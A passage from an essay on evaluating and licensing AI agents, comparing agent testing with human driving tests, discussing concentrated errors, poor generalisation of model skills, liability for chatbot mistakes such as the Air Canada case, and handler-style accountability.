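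Errors can also concentrate on individuals whom no list of groups would identify. If a clerk makes independent mistakes on 1% of requests, a customer who sends ten requests a year has about a one-in-ten chance of any error and almost no chance of three. An agent might instead make only one kind of mistake, failing to match one customer in 150 to the right record, perhaps because of an unusual name. Its failure rate is lower, at 0.67%, but that customer gets a wrong decision every time, at every shop that uses the agent. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), see this repetition as the main wrong in arbitrary automated decisions. One employer's odd hiring rule does a candidate limited harm, but the same rule in every employer's software can shut the candidate out of work. A shop can reduce the harm by having a person handle the next request from anyone who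 has had a wrong decision.

### Why a short exam is enough for a driver

Defenders of outcome tests often reply that society already licenses people whose choices nobody can predict. A driving examiner in Britain watches a candidate for about 40 minutes and cannot predict how they will drive on a motorway in fog ten years later. Pilots and doctors train for much longer, but nobody can predict their decisions either. Defenders argue that if such tests are good enough for people, a much longer test should be good enough for a machine.

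The comparison with a driving test is weak because the test provides almost no statistical evidence. By the rule of three, 40 minutes without a serious mistake shows with 95% confidence only that the candidate makes fewer than about 4.5 serious mistakes an hour, and no regulator would approve a robotaxi on that basis.

A short driving test works because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. A candidate who stops for pedestrians in the rain will also stop for them in the snow. The candidate can recognise a child in a costume as a child, and doesn't want to die. There are also decades of records on millions of drivers who passed similar tests. The test mainly establishes that the candidate belongs to a population whose crash rate insurers already know. Licensing bodies are more careful where skill carries over less reliably. Airline pilots, for example, need a separate qualification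 for each type of large aircraft and have to return to the simulator regularly.

It is much harder to guess how an AI agent's skills will carry over to new situations than how a person's will. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models did worse when somebody merely reworded an instruction. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave three language models written descriptions of patients, and the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When members of the public described the same cases in their own words and relied on the models' help, these people identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people without the models. Those models date from 2024 and current ones are far stronger, so the gap may well have narrowed. But a human doctor who scored 95% on the written cases would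 not normally lose most of that ability when talking to patients.

Each new model is also a new kind of candidate, so there are no earlier drivers of its kind to judge it by. That could change for systems that stay much the same for years. Waymo's 271 million miles are a better record than any individual human has, and they support a conclusion about the next million miles in the same cities without any theory of how its software makes decisions.

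Unlike a licensing exam, which covers only the person who takes it, a test of one agent applies to every identical copy. This makes it practical for developers to give an agent a million trials, when a human candidate gets 40 minutes. The comparison with licensing therefore supports approving agents for narrower tasks after far longer tests, but not approving them on an exam designed for people.

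### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Licensing also relies on punishment. A driver who knows that speeding can lead to a fine, a lost licence or prison has a reason to drive carefully when no examiner is watching. The shop can switch its agent off, but there is little reason to think this would deter the agent the way losing a licence deters a driver.

Companies can be deterred, though, and for ordinary losses that may be enough. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. For products sold after December 9, 2026, new EU rules make manufacturers of defective software liable for injuries, damaged property and destroyed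 data even if they were not at fault. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, such as a refund that is too small.

Blame is harder to assign than compensation. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox in which it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for a technical failure that nobody could specifically have anticipated, even though everyone knows that autonomous systems sometimes fail. A certificate makes that general risk explicit. A shop that accepts a 1% failure limit on 73,000 requests a year has accepted up to 730 failures, so it can hardly call the next one unforeseeable. That is a good reason to make the shop pay compensation, but a much weaker basis for convicting a military commander of a war crime, which usually requires proof of intent or something close to it. The relatives of someone killed by mistake may want more than money.

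A police dog may be a closer precedent than a doctor. Nobody can explain exactly how a dog detects explosives, or hold it responsible for a mistake. Police forces test the dog and its handler together, repeat the test regularly, and hold the handler accountable for deciding when to use the dog and when to doubt it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) proposes treating the people who work with opaque military AI as handlers, within a framework of training and use built on trust, because technical fixes alone probably can't solve many of the problems. Similarly, a clerk who had worked with the refund agent for months might learn which of its decisions to check. But a dog changes little from week to week, whereas a supplier's update can in effect replace the agent the clerk has learned to work with.
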